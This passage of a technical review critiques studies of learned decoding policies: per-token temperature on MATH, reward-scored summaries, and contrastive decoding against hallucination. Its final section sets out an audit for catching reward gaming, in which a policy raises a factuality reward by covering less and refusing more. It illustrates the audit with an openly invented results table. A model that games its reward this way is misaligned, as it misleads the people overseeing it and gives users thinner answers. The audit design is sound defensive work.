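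Entropy doesn't explain it either, since the policy trained on entropy alone averaged only 72.03% over three seeds. This is the most useful ablation in the three studies, but REINFORCE might miss a good entropy rule that a direct search over thresholds would find.

The size of the gain is still surprising. With ordinary prompts, a single answer from the per-token policy was correct 80.8% of the time, while eight answers from the per-prompt policy included a correct one only 78.5% of the time. Temperature can't reorder the candidates at any token, so the per-token policy would have to steer the model towards solutions that eight ordinary attempts usually missed. It could do this because an early choice changes everything after it. But the gain could also come from a difference in the test set-up, such as how the program reads the final answer or where it cuts off long ones. Running every method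 through the same code and reporting how many answers had no readable result would settle this.

Su and colleagues report three runs and 95% margins of error, but the margins for the per-prompt policy match a simple calculation based on 5,000 questions, so they seem to leave out variation between training runs. That variation might explain a one-point difference, but it would have to be very large to explain a ten-point one.

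There is less evidence about length and speed. Su and colleagues found only moderate shifts in length, but their labelled plots cover a fixed setting and the per-prompt policy, not the per-token one. They report no timings. The per-token tables cover only Qwen3-4B on MATH, so it is unknown whether the large gain carries over to other models or subjects.

When tested on new subjects, a per-prompt policy trained on MATH solved 12.8% of the CodeContests problems, compared with 11.4% for the best fixed setting, a difference within the margin of error. On AIME 2025, a harder mathematics competition, it solved 71.1% with the model's long reasoning mode switched on. The comparison figure of 65.6% came from the Qwen team's report instead of a new run, so other differences between the two tests could explain the gap.

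Using the same exact check for training and testing is acceptable here because the target is a correct final answer and the test problems are new. It doesn't support any claim about factual writing.

### Summaries scored by their own reward

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their policy on new texts but scored it with the composite reward from training:

| Frozen model and texts | Greedy | Temperature 0.3 | Policy |
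|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, how-to guides | 0.333 | 0.369 | 0.390 |
| Granite, scientific articles | 0.220 | 0.275 | 0.353 |
| Granite, book chapters | 0.147 | 0.212 | 0.277 |
| Qwen, how-to guides | 0.114 | 0.140 | 0.204 |
| Qwen, scientific articles | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.226 |
| Qwen, book chapters | 0.014 | 0.083 | 0.147 |

The policy has the highest score in every row. The largest percentage gain, 950% for Qwen on book chapters, comes from dividing by a greedy score close to zero. The gain over the fixed temperature in that row is 77%.

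The static baseline is weak. Bhardwaj and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.3 as a common, cautious setting for summaries and didn't tune it. In every row, moving from greedy decoding to 0.3 produced between 28% and 63% of the policy's total gain. The policy could use temperatures up to 1.2. If the score keeps rising above 0.3, a fixed temperature of 0.6 or 0.8 might produce much of the remaining gain, and testing five or six values would take little work.

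The ablation on scientific articles is a reason to doubt that the summaries improved. When ROUGE was the only reward, the policy did no better than the fixed temperature. When the reward also included terms for length and repetition, the policy scored 0.448 and the fixed temperature 0.400. The policy may therefore have learned mainly to meet the length target and avoid repeated words, which can help a small model that rambles but doesn't make its summaries more accurate.

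Scoring the existing summaries again would answer most of these questions. A researcher could report ROUGE, length and repetition separately for the policy trained on the full reward, and ask people to compare its summaries with those generated at a tuned temperature, without knowing which is which. The study also has no repeated runs or margins of error. With 100 prompts per run, a difference as small as Granite's 0.021 on how-to guides could be chance.

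### Does contrasting itself reduce hallucination?

ActLCD assumes that layer contrasting often corrects errors and that the policy only has to find the tokens where it should be applied. Recent work on models that describe images casts some doubt on related methods. These methods run the model twice, once normally and once with an input meant to cause hallucination, such as a noisy image. They then favour tokens that score higher in the normal run, using a cut-off like DoLa's.

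Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, separated the effect of the contrast from the effect of the cut-off. They used two contrastive methods on 500 images. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative parts of it. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention an object missing from the image:

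| Decoding method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the cut-off only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding had the lowest rate for all three models. The cut-off alone beat both contrastive methods on two models and came between them on the third. The cut-off removes unlikely tokens, which makes sampling more like greedy decoding. A contrastive method that uses the cut-off can therefore look effective when its baseline is ordinary sampling.

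Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrast with random noise of a similar size. With LLaVA, the rate was 51.4% when noise replaced VCD's contrast and 51.5% when it replaced SID's. They do not specify whether each candidate token received its own random number. If all the candidates at a step shared one, their relative probabilities would stay the same, and the control would have the same effect as the cut-off alone. Either way, VCD's contrast did worse than the noise control, which added no information about the image.

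Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report more mixed results in *CONCOR*. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B which of five objects appeared in each of 2,000 images and applied no cut-off. Besides VCD and SID, they tested ICD, which adds a misleading instruction, and AvisC, which selects parts of the image by the attention the model gives them. They checked whether each method moved the scores towards the object that was there, and counted the errors it corrected and introduced.

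| Method | Shifts in the right direction | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Accuracy | Accuracy at triple strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD hurt performance here, while the other three methods helped. The results also varied by model, so a method that works with one may fail with another. For example, ICD lowered accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8% on the larger InstructBLIP model.

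The figures for SID support the idea behind ActLCD, which is to learn when to contrast. A perfect switch would keep SID's 288 corrections and avoid its 81 new errors, raising accuracy from 81.5% to 85.5%. For AvisC, a perfect switch would add less than one point. Learning when to contrast is therefore most valuable when the contrast corrects many answers but also introduces many errors. A designer can measure the possible gain before training anything.

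Neither study tested layer contrasting in a text-only model, so they don't show that DoLa or ActLCD fails. The explanation based on greedy decoding also doesn't apply directly, because Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding as their baseline, and a cut-off alone changes nothing when the program always takes the top token. A researcher could still use the noise control by replacing the contrast with noise of the same size at the tokens where ActLCD switches on, giving each surviving candidate its own random number. If the gains remained, knowledge from the later layers could not be the reason for them.

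Yes-or-no tests also need separate results for questions whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no. On questions about whether an object was in an image, Chen and colleagues found that SID raised correct "yes" answers from 74.4% to 78.3%, but also raised false ones from 8.1% to 8.9%. Its overall accuracy was slightly higher than AvisC's, even though AvisC improved on both kinds of question. StrategyQA also uses yes-or-no questions, but Zhang and colleagues give only the overall accuracy. Separate results would show whether ActLCD improves the model's reasoning or just makes it give the more common answer more often.

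### Auditing a policy for gaming

A policy trained on a factuality reward needs an audit during training as well as a final test. The audit compares the reward with three measurements that training doesn't use: the share of claims that people find true, the share of required points that answers cover, and the refusal rate. Coverage and the refusal rate are needed to detect a policy that has learned to say less or refuse.

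The main cost is checking claims, so it helps to work out the sample size in advance. Suppose 80% of the claims under the tuned static baseline are true, and the designer wants to detect a fall to 75%. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a 5% false-alarm rate, the number of independent claims needed from each version is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.80\times0.20+0.75\times0.25)}{0.05^2}\approx1{,}090$$

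Claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. With five claims from each answer and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the number of claims needed grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 1,960. Checking one random claim from each of 1,090 answers is more efficient, because generating an answer takes much less time than checking a claim. At two minutes per claim, the checking takes about 36 hours instead of 65. About 290 claims are enough to detect a fall of ten points.

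The same 1,090 answers are enough for the other two measurements. Detecting a rise in refusals from 2% to 5% takes about 585 answers. Detecting a fall of 0.05 in average coverage takes about 390, if coverage has a standard deviation of 0.25. The people who check the answers shouldn't know which version produced them or what reward they received.

The designer should write the stopping rule before training starts. Under one possible rule, the share of true claims may fall by at most 5 points and coverage by at most 0.05, while refusals may rise by at most 3 points, all relative to the static baseline. A version passes only if the whole confidence interval for each change stays within its limit. With three planned audits, using 98.3% intervals instead of 95% accounts for the repeated checks. Training stops at the first version that fails, and the designer goes back to the last one that passed.

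These invented results show the rule at work:

| Version | Average reward | True claims | Coverage | Refusals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static baseline | 0.70 | 80% | 0.62 | 2% | – |
| First audit | 0.74 | 83% | 0.62 | 2% | Pass |
| Second audit | 0.78 | 84% | 0.60 | 3% | Pass |
| Third audit | 0.83 | 84% | 0.53 | 8% | Fail |

At the second audit, coverage could have fallen by as much as 0.046 and refusals risen by as much as 2.6 points, both just within the limits. At the third, the reward has risen by another 0.05, but the share of true claims hasn't changed. Coverage is 0.09 below the baseline (interval 0.06 to 0.12), and refusals are up by 6 points. The policy has started to increase its reward by saying less, and checking only the share of true claims would not have revealed this.

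An average can also hide a form of gaming that is still rare. At each audit, someone should read the 50 or so answers whose rewards most exceed those of the static baseline's answers to the same prompts. If many share an odd feature, such as the same vague opening, the designer can count how often it appears in the full sample and add a limit on it.

The chosen version then needs a final test on prompts that no audit has used. Picking the best of several versions favours the one that was lucky in its audit, so its audit scores tend to be slightly too high.
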